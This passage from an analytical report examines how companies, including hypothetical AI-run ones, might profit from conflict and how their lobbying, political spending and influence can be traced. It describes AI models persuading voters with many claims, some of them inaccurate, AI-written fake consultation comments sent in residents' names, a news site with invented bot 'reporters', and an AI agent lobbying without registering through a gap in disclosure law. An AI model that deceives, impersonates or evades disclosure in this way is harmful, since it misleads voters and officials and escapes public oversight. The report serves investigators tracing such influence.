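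The company could prefer war even if the gap between the two shares were smaller. If its share of negotiated gains is below about 30%, it would get less from even the full 65 than from war. But if it got 25% in both cases, it would accept any settlement above 47. An investigator should therefore try to find out who would run the seized assets and on what terms, and compare that with what the company would get from a treaty. Draft licences and promises of exclusive rights may be more useful evidence than the company's size.

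### A company that is already failing

Debt makes war attractive for a different reason. Suppose the company again gets 40% of A's chips whether A settles or fights, but owes 20 and has no other assets. The settlement of 45 brings in 18, all of which goes to creditors, so the owners get nothing. If A fights and wins, the company receives 40, pays 0.75 towards the war and 20 to its creditors, and keeps 19.25. If A loses, the owners still get nothing, because they aren't liable for the company's debts. They therefore get 9.6 on average from war, and would reject any settlement below about 74.

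This gamble is bad for the creditors. They would get 18 from the settlement, but either 20 or nothing from a war, which averages 10. They have good reason to oppose the company's lobbying if they learn of it in time. Political scientists describe a leader who starts or prolongs a war to avoid losing office as "gambling for resurrection", and the company's owners are doing much the same with the creditors' money.

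An AI-run company could get into this position by signing a long electricity contract and then losing the customers who were meant to pay for it. Its AI manager might also have instructions that encourage the gamble. The instructions in Project Vend, for example, included a warning about bankruptcy. An agent that treats bankruptcy as the worst possible outcome has no reason to prefer a small bankruptcy to a huge one. The trial was not designed to test whether agents take bigger risks under such instructions.

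### Companies that gained from American intervention

The evidence that companies have gained from intervention abroad comes from the Cold War, and all the companies in it were run by people.

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied what happened to share prices when governments secretly approved coups. They examined five CIA attempts to overthrow a government that had expropriated a publicly listed multinational, in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They chose only attempts for which the CIA's planning documents are now public. From these documents they dated 22 secret events, mostly approvals of a coup or its funding, but also some cancellations. They then checked whether the expropriated companies' shares moved more than overall market movements would explain.

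Share prices did rise. The estimates imply a gain of about 1.6% in the four days starting with an approval for the average company, whose expropriated assets came to 17.9% of its market value. A company that had lost all its assets to the target government would have gained about 9.4% over those four days and 13.4% over sixteen, but no company in the sample had lost everything.

Several checks suggest that the secret decisions caused the rise. Prices showed no trend before the approvals, and the effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates up to forty days earlier or later. When a government called off a coup, the shares of a fully expropriated company would have fallen by 11.7% within four days. In the successful coups, the approvals added roughly three times as much to share prices as the coups themselves, so investors had priced in most of the benefit before anyone acted.

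Cuba was an exception, with no effect. The plans may have been too widely known to count as news, or investors may have expected them to fail.

The evidence from Guatemala is mixed, but it suggests that a company's gain from a coup depends heavily on who controls the property afterwards. Shares in United Fruit, an American company that had lost most of its land there, seem to have fallen during the coup, though the estimate is imprecise. Dube and colleagues attribute the fall to the first junta, which opposed returning the land. Yet on 28 June 1954, which they count as the first day of the new regime, the gain for a fully expropriated company would have been 22.7%. The CIA's candidate, Carlos Castillo Armas, was not yet in power. He took over after four interim governments in eleven days and eventually returned the company's property. Companies always recovered their property after a successful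 coup, whereas in Chile the compensation offered had fallen sharply once Salvador Allende's government came to power in 1970. This contrast closely resembles the position of the company that gets 40% of seized gains and 25% of negotiated ones.

The study doesn't show that the companies caused the coups. Dube and colleagues could not identify who was trading, or tell whether profits influenced American officials more than ideology or strategy did. They record that ITT, an American telecommunications company, offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Allende. By their figures, ITT's expropriated property in Chile was worth about $107 million, more than 100 times the offer. The sample also contains only companies with an obvious interest in a coup, so it can't show how often companies in general gain from intervention.

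In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) looked at trade in 166 countries between 1947 and 1989. They marked each year in which a country had a leader whom the CIA had installed or was helping to keep in power. Fifty-one countries had at least one such year. Chile, for example, is marked from 1964 to 1988, except for 1971 and 1972, under Allende. They then compared each country's trade in the marked years with its trade in other years, allowing for worldwide changes and for things like income and trade costs.

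Berger and colleagues estimate that a country's imports from the United States were 28% to 29% higher in the years when the CIA supported its leader. Total imports did not change, so American exporters were taking sales from those of other countries. Exports to the United States did not rise either, as they probably would have if trade had simply become easier. The increase in imports from the United States was largest in goods that American firms were relatively bad at producing, and it was close to zero in countries where the government made up the smallest share of the economy. Berger and colleagues conclude that the new leaders' governments were buying American products directly. American aid and loans explain at most 16% of the effect.

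These results are less certain than those on share prices. When Berger and colleagues compared only the years on either side of a change, they found an increase of 8.5% that could be due to chance, although they expected this method to understate the effect. Ćorić (2016), in *CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War*, confirmed most of their results with different data, but found that tariff changes unrelated to the CIA could also explain the rise in imports. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Commercial Imperialism?"*, reproduced the original tables and found that the effect was sensitive to adding controls and removing outliers, though some of their changes strengthened it. American exporters probably gained, but it is unclear how much. The role of lobbying is an inference, since Berger and colleagues say only that the pressure "most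 likely" came from firms that expected to sell more.

Neither study measured how much the interventions harmed the United States. Covert operations against much weaker countries harmed Americans little compared with a war, and most of the harm fell on the people of those countries. The two studies are therefore evidence that companies can profit when their government uses force or subversion abroad, but not that they can profit when their own state loses by it, as in the chip example.

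### Why the company might prefer peace

People have long argued that business stands to lose more from war than to gain. Norman Angell made the argument famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910), where he held that modern wealth depends on credit and trade, which conquest destroys. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argued in *Appeasing Bankers* (2007) that financiers tend to be among the most cautious groups in a country when war threatens. The VOC's ruin in the war of 1780 also fits the argument, although the company had profited from earlier wars.

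The chip example supports it in one important case. Suppose the company does business in both countries and receives 40% of each country's chips. It will have 40 however they divide the chips, and war can only add costs. The two shares don't need to be equal. If the company bears 5% of each side's war costs, a 10% share of B's chips is enough to make it indifferent between war and the settlement of 45, and with any larger share it would want A to sign.

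A company with many customers abroad is therefore unlikely to push for conflict, unless it expects to lose them anyway. If B is about to ban its products, for example, the company has no reason to protect its sales there. Foreign sales give a company a reason to prefer peace only if it can expect to keep them under the settlement.

### Whether AI management changes the sum

An AI-run company has a manager that bears none of the burdens of war and few staff who could be called up. It may also have no real home country, since it can register elsewhere and run its software in rented data centres. Suppose this cuts its share of A's war costs from 5% to nothing. It would then prefer war to any settlement below 50, rather than below 48.1, and its gain from rejecting the offer of 45 would rise from 1.25 to 2. The change is small because the company already bore so little of the cost.

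But managers are also restrained by things that don't appear in a company's accounts. A director with a son in the army might refuse to lobby for a profitable war, and replacing that director with an AI system would remove that restraint. It's hard to say how strong the restraint was, since plenty of directors with children have lobbied for war anyway. An AI system might also be more reluctant than the director if it had been trained to avoid causing serious harm. An analyst can estimate the company's financial interest in war without knowing how reluctant its managers are, but would need to know this to predict whether the company would act on that interest.

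The company's hardware matters more to this calculation. The company can move its software to another country in hours, but it can't move a data centre out of the way of an attack. If war adds an expected loss of 1.25 to the company's share of A's costs, the company no longer gains by rejecting 45. A one-in-eight chance of losing a data centre worth 10 would add that much.

This restraint is weaker in the two more dangerous cases. The company that gets less from a settlement than from a seizure gains 8 from war, so only a much larger threat to its data centres would deter it. A failing company has in effect already lost its data centres to its creditors, so it has less to lose if they are destroyed. Renting also weakens the restraint, because the building's owner bears much of the loss, although the company still needs somewhere to run its AI manager.

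Whether the company gains also depends on the kind of conflict. If A bans a competitor from B, an AI-run company in A may gain customers while its data centres stay safe from attack, and the rest of the country pays higher prices. B may retaliate by stopping chip exports, which would hurt a company that needs new chips every year but might help one that has just stocked up. So AI-run companies may well be cautious about wars near their data centres and much less cautious about sanctions, bans and seizures, even though those measures can lead to a war that none of the companies wanted.

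An investigator can estimate most of these numbers from ordinary business records. Sales by country and the location of data centres show what the company would lose. Supply contracts and licences show what it would get from a settlement, and loan agreements show how close it is to having nothing left to lose. Insurance policies are also useful because they commonly exclude war damage. If the company has asked the government to cover that damage, it is trying to pass on the cost that would otherwise give it the best reason to want peace.

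## Tracing lobbying and political money

In the 1770s the English East India Company had many allies in the House of Commons, some of whom owned its stock while others had grown rich in its service. Gautam Mukunda claims in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a Bloomberg column republished in The Star, that nearly a quarter of the House "held its stock or drew its pay", but he gives no source. A quarter of the House's 558 members would be about 140.

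*The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* gives a much smaller number for members who had returned from the Company's service, the so-called nabobs. Their number rose steadily to about 45 between 1784 and 1790, or 8% of the House. The share in the 1770s was presumably lower, so most of Mukunda's quarter would have to be ordinary stockholders. That could be right, since anyone could buy the stock, and £500 of it carried a vote in the Company's own elections. But a member with £500 at stake was hardly in the Company's pay. At best, Mukunda's figure is an unconfirmed estimate of how many members stood to lose if the Company failed.

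Even the nabobs never acted as a single interest group, so they had limited influence on laws about India. In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy. The Company's supporters may have helped it get the loan, but they couldn't stop the Regulating Act of the same year, which gave ministers more control over how it governed.

A list of allies is therefore useful mainly when compared with their votes. The Spectator tried this in January 1831. It counted eighteen members who had served in India, six of them on Company pensions of £1,000 to £2,000 a year, and reported how the directors in the House had just voted. That vote was on the Civil List, which paid for the royal household, so it was a poor test of loyalty to the Company.

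### How money becomes policy, and where it leaves records

Companies pay lobbyists largely for access. Issue One, a campaign group, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in the second quarter of 2026. American companies must report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which bills they discussed and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials or reveal what they asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that an entry about a bill doesn't show whether the company supports it. An assessor needs officials' calendars and the company's letters to find these missing details.

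A company may also supply the wording of a law. *Buying Amendments?* (Amy McKay, 2020) used plagiarism-detection software to match health lobbyists' letters with senators' amendments to the Affordable Care Act, and linked the matches to campaign contributions. The same method would work on chip laws if the assessor can get the letters. Freedom-of-information requests can obtain drafts sent to US agencies, but not those sent to Congress, which is exempt.

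Campaign money leaves the best records, though they have limits. A company's political action committee can give candidates only small sums. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic's committee relies on voluntary gifts from employees, capped at $5,000 per person a year. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. They report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, and Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* tracks the AI industry's spending race by race.

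Disclosure records don't show where political money came from when the named donor is a front. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that one network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules. Voters may not realise that AI money is involved either. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded committees had generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, and ran advertisements that never mentioned AI.

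Jobs are the hardest form of influence to trace. American lobbyists must list the senior government posts they held in the previous twenty years, so those posts are easy to check. The tracking service Legis1 found that one of Anthropic's lobbyists had spent eleven years as a congresswoman's chief of staff. But an official who hopes for a later job leaves no record until they take it, and the reward may go to a relative. In the eighteenth century, British ministers used East India Company posts to win political support in Scotland.

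### What the AI industry spent in 2025 and 2026

People run OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and the other companies that now spend heavily in Washington, and these companies often lobby against one another. Their spending is evidence of what a fast-growing industry can buy, but not of how an AI manager would spend.

Anthropic spent $1.01 million on its own lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. It declared $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), when OpenAI spent about $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the third quarter Anthropic had reached $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip designer Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Older technology firms still spend more. Meta spent $5.9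 million in the quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The three companies' figures add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives a combined total of about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why their figures add up to less than POGO's total. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported. A company's own total should already include those fees, so adding them risks counting the same money twice.

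Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, a network started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit not fund election activity, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

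The table combines figures from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
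| New York's 12th district | Over $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Tech Influence Watch's total is lower, at $79 million according to Stan, but it covers only 68 House and Senate seats. State races, overheads and spending by nonprofit arms may account for much of the difference. Neither total includes everything the donors gave. Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

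Win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Winners also don't always do what their backers want. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

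Bores, who had co-written New York's main AI safety law, lost the June primary in the state's 12th district. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the bill and also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending removed an opponent without changing the district's position. Mukunda thinks the spending still worked, because every politician now knows that the industry will pay millions to defeat a critic. An assessor could test this by checking whether legislators dropped or weakened AI bills after June. The opposite may have happened by November, when most voters polled said AI would do more harm than good.

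Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit. An AI-run company with few employees would face much less of that pressure.

### Chip export controls

Export controls are a mild form of conflict between states, and AI companies have lobbied both for and against them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Nvidia, which sells the chips, attacked the rule publicly. In March Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, asked the White House to tighten controls so that American adversaries would develop AI more slowly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before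 companies would have had to comply.

That April the administration required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25% of the revenue.

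The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia opposed it and Anthropic supported it. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final bill left it out. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. Anthropic listed that bill among its lobbying subjects for July to September, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Nvidia lobbied on export controls in the same quarter.

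Nvidia got most of what it asked the administration for, but this doesn't prove lobbying was the reason. Some officials argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed from China. These motives could have produced the same decision without a visit from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The best evidence would be internal documents showing what officials intended before Huang met Trump, what Huang told them and what they decided afterwards.

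Registered spending explains even less. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, little more than a thousandth of what one licensing decision had cost it. A small bill doesn't mean a small effort, because even extensive lobbying is unlikely to strain the budget of a company with so much at stake, and a chief executive who can phone the president may not need to spend much.

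The episode is also mildly reassuring about the risk of war. Governments treated chips as something they could license, tax and trade for magnets, the kind of bargaining Fearon expects over a divisible good. Officials also heard from companies with opposing interests. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White as saying that the industry's political fights mirror the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. This rivalry would offer less protection if the companies found a common interest, or if several AI-run companies used the same model and reached the same view of what to lobby for.

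### What AI changes about lobbying

An AI agent can write a competent letter to a legislator for a few cents and adapt its argument to that legislator's votes, donors and local employers. It can also read every bill and proposed rule, which only companies with large government-affairs departments could attempt before.

John Nay tested a primitive version of AI lobbying in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003 summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of public companies. The model had to judge whether each bill was relevant to the company and give an explanation and a confidence level. It then drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor proposing changes. One such letter, written on behalf of the drug maker Alkermes, was about a bill on Medicare prices.

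The model judged relevance correctly 75.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "irrelevant". Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2%. Nay's result is out of date because current models are far more capable. He also measured only whether the model could identify relevant bills. Nobody sent the letters, so the test couldn't show whether they would persuade anyone.

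In a 2020 field experiment, published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 American state legislators emails that appeared to come from constituents. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3, an older model, wrote others. Legislators replied to the machine-written ones only about two percentage points less often. But a reply doesn't show that a legislator would change a vote, and emails from supposed constituents are not the same as a company's lobbying.

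*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Jiseon Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies language models and other machine learning to lobbying reports to infer which groups supported, opposed or wanted to amend which bills. The resulting dataset covers about 279,000 positions held by 12,000 groups on 42,000 bills. An assessor could use such a dataset to identify positions that the filings leave out, though some of these are predictions and need checking against a company's own letters. An AI-run company could use the same data to find allies and undecided legislators.

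No known published experiment has shown an AI agent running a whole lobbying campaign and changing an official decision. Mass-produced AI letters may matter less than they seem to, because legislators' offices will learn to ignore them and rely more on people they know. AI-run companies probably have the greatest advantage on obscure questions, such as the technical threshold in a chip rule, where an official may receive only three or four detailed submissions and have no time to write an alternative. A small change to that threshold can decide which country's factories may buy a machine.

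### A lobbying law written for individuals

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company must register its own lobbying once it has an employee who counts as a lobbyist and it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who makes more than one lobbying contact for pay and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Elsewhere the act uses "person or entity" to include corporations, so "individual" almost certainly means a human.

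Suppose an AI agent emails every member of a Senate committee on behalf of the company it runs. The emails are probably lobbying contacts, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers electronic messages and defines a contact by its recipient and subject. But the company employs no lobbyist, so on a plain reading of the act it has no duty to register, and it could spend millions this way without appearing in any filing.

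A court might treat the person who set up the agent, or whose name is on the emails, as having made the contacts. That person would still count as a lobbyist only if lobbying took at least a fifth of their time, and an agent could reduce two days' work a week to an hour. Companies run by people can use the same loophole. It no longer works once a company has one employee who qualifies as a lobbyist, because the company must then report all its lobbying costs, presumably including software, or once it hires an outside lobbying firm, which must name its clients. A company that stayed out of the register would therefore give up most of the meetings and personal contacts that lobbyists sell.

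The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is harder to avoid. It applies to any person, including a corporation, who does political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal. An American company whose AI agent lobbied for a foreign government would have to register, even if no human took part in the lobbying. The act exempts people who lobby for foreign businesses and have already registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A company with no human lobbyists may be unable to register under that law, in which case it could not use the exemption. The 1938 act may not cover a foreign company that lobbies for itself with software running abroad, because the duty to register falls on a representative acting within the United States, and there may not be one.

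American election law bars foreign nationals from spending on elections, and Federal Election Commission rules also bar them from taking part in a company's decisions about that spending. An AI system is neither a foreign citizen nor a foreign organisation, even if a foreign company trained it, so an American firm could let a foreign developer's model choose which candidates to support. If the developer had deliberately trained the model to favour certain candidates, the developer would arguably be taking part in the decision, but this would be very hard to prove. An AI-run company with no staff would have no employees to fund a committee like Anthropic's, but it could still give unlimited sums to a super PAC.

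The EU's transparency register has a broader definition, covering any natural or legal person or informal group that tries to influence the EU institutions. A company is therefore covered whether people or software send its messages. But registration is mainly a condition for some kinds of access, such as meeting a commissioner or holding a pass to the Parliament, so a company that only sends emails can lobby without registering. Registered companies must declare their lobbying costs and staff time. An entry with a large budget and almost no staff would be a good reason to ask whether AI is doing the lobbying.

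### When lobbying aims at confrontation abroad

Talk of foreign threats is weak evidence that a company wants conflict, and the policies it lobbies for are a better guide. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the billionaires funding pro-AI committees say they are trying to stop the United States from losing to China. Their main network is asking for a national rulebook that overrides state laws, which would benefit its donors without any confrontation.

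Lobbying for subsidies or faster permits at home is ordinary, even if taxpayers lose by it, but lobbying for a ban on a foreign rival or the seizure of foreign assets can provoke retaliation that harms the rest of the country. In October 2025, for example, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths shortly after the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The two governments suspended these measures within weeks. A company that keeps pressing for such a measure after retaliation has made the harm to its country clear is probably not taking that harm into account.

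A company's reaction to a possible settlement is even better evidence of whether it is pushing for conflict. A company that needs chips should welcome a treaty that supplies them, unless it would get more from a seizure. An assessor should be suspicious if the company responds to each concession by the other state with a new demand, or lobbies against inspections that would make a deal enforceable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the influence of AI companies among the things that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI, partly by worsening the effects of states' refusal to accept international verification. He considers that influence reversible.

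Anthropic's lobbying for tighter chip controls shows why no single sign is enough. Anthropic is asking for a measure against another state and would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but it also gives security reasons that many officials without a stake in the company share. It would help to know whether China could do anything that would lead Anthropic to support lifting the controls, because that would leave room for a bargain. Nvidia's preference for trade doesn't prove public spirit either, since a company can profit from peaceful sales that weaken its country's defences.

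Lobbying can also lead to a conflict the company never wanted. In 1773 the East India Company had warehouses full of unsold tea. Parliament let it ship tea directly to the American colonies, but the prime minister, Lord North, kept the tax on tea there even though the Company's supporters had asked him to drop it. Colonists in Boston threw the tea into the harbour that December, and by 1775 Britain was at war in America. An assessor reading the Company's letters would have seen only a firm trying to sell its stock, so assessors also have to ask how people in the new market will react.

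## Tracing control over what officials and voters know

A company can influence a government without asking it for anything, by supplying the facts that officials and voters base their opinions on. Before the 1954 coup in Guatemala, United Fruit's publicist, Edward Bernays, took American journalists on guided tours of the country, and they wrote articles warning of a communist threat. A register of lobbyists wouldn't have recorded the tours. Historians disagree about how much the campaign mattered, since President Eisenhower's government had its own reasons to fear communism.

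A company that wants a confrontation would try to change what people believe about the chance of winning, the rival's intentions or what they would lose by compromising. In the chip example, a government that puts its chance of winning above 0.80 turns down every offer B would make. The same offer is worth less to officials if they think B will use the deal to demand more later. Overestimating what they would lose at home by settling has a similar effect. The company can create these beliefs without lying, by passing on only the true facts that favour its case.

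### Persuading the public

Voters rarely estimate the odds of a war. It is probably easier to convince them that a foreign government can't be trusted, or that they would lose their jobs because of a concession. Fearon argued in a 1994 article that leaders who back down in public lose political support at home. If a company persuades voters that a concession is a surrender, a leader who makes it will lose more support, and may therefore reject an offer they privately think is good.

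In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, each instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of those conversations' effect remained a month later.

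The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to provide facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. But many of the extra claims were wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make things up was no more persuasive.

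Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and it still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

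The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. It then sent about 50 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 at once, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants who read more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable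 effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A company would therefore have to persuade people shortly before a decision or keep talking to them, and nobody has yet tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

A bigger doubt is whether the effect would last if someone argued the other side. Each conversation had one persuader and no opponent. A voter thinking about a war would also hear from politicians, newspapers, friends and perhaps other chatbots. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that strong arguments on opposite sides tend to offset each other. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that the average persuasive effect of contacting voters before a general election was zero.

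A company would also have trouble reaching enough people. If 5% of voters had a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 experiments, the average opinion of the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. The effect could be larger in an obscure dispute over chip licences, where voters have no firm opinion and few people are paying to argue the other side. If voters already use a company's chatbot every day, the company would reach far more than 5% of them, though mostly in conversations about other things.

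Persuasion by chatbot is hard to trace because the conversations, unlike television advertisements, are private. An assessor can ask the company's chatbot the same questions about the dispute every week, from ordinary accounts, and compare its answers with those of other developers' models. If its answers about a foreign state became harsher soon after that state cancelled the company's licence, the change would be suspicious. But the news about that state may have changed at the same time, and the comparison can help show whether that explains the harsher answers.

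### Flooding a consultation

Governments hold public consultations on tariffs, export rules and licences, which can start or worsen a dispute, but not on whether to go to war. Mass comments could exaggerate the harm a compromise would do, for example by making it seem that thousands of small firms would suffer if the government relaxed a ban. They are unlikely to change what officials believe about a rival's strength or intentions.

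A campaign in Southern California shows how this can work, although people organised it and it concerned gas heaters. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people, voted on rules to encourage a switch to electric heat pumps. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the district had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, and its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. An opinion article on ArcaMax says the consultant behind it had ties to the natural gas industry.

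The number and content of the comments had made the agency suspicious. Its executive director had received an email thanking him for his "opposition" to a rule, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Staff contacted a sample of the supposed commenters, and at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to a campaigners' press release, CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), which also says that nobody knows who paid. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and a second one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

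A letter that software drafts and a resident agrees to send is not very different from the form letters campaigns have used for decades, but sending it in the resident's name without asking is impersonation. The three denials suggest that some impersonation took place, but they can't show how much. Even the software's role is uncertain, since Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The vote would have been a tie if a single member had switched sides, but that doesn't prove the comments decided it.

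People can flood a public consultation with fake comments without using AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, but the attorney general found no evidence that the companies knew their contractors were inventing signatures. AI makes fake comments harder to detect because it can word each one differently, so officials can no longer rely on finding the same paragraph thousands of times.

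Officials could estimate the share of fake comments by contacting a random sample of the people named on them. If 100 people reply and all confirm that they wrote, the share of fakes is probably below 3%. This works only if the people who reply are typical. Someone who never wrote to the agency may ignore an email, and some of the addresses may belong to nobody, so telephone calls and letters are a better test. An assessor should also ask the platform for its contract, because who paid matters more than which program wrote the text. The client may be another front, as with some of the super PAC money.

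An agency can make flooding less effective by treating 20,000 versions of one argument as one argument. Civil servants can probably do this, but an elected board may find it hard to ignore 20,000 apparently angry residents.

### A news site written by AI

A company can also invent the source from which journalists, officials and chatbots get their facts. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, April 2026) describes Acutus, a site that had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming an author or editor. Johnston started looking into it after a supposed reporter named "Michael Chen" emailed the advocacy group Encode to request a written interview about an AI bill. He found no sign that Chen existed. A detection program classified 69% of the site's articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written.

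Detection programs can be wrong, but the site's public code was stronger evidence. It included a button for generating a draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". The operators published all 42 articles that an automatic review had marked as needing revision, half of them within ten seconds of dealing with the last correction.

Barnett cites the site as a documented case of an AI company "apparently" funding attacks on its critics. Johnston's evidence for the funding is weaker than his evidence that AI wrote the articles. He links the site to Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm whose president had promoted the site and is quoted there as a source. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president helped fund. Johnston found no record of a payment and presents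 the link to OpenAI as an inference.

Futurism likewise calls the link "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future and OpenAI have distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Johnston isn't neutral, because he runs The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, as Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* points out. AI almost certainly wrote most of the site and Novus was probably involved, but who paid for it is unknown.

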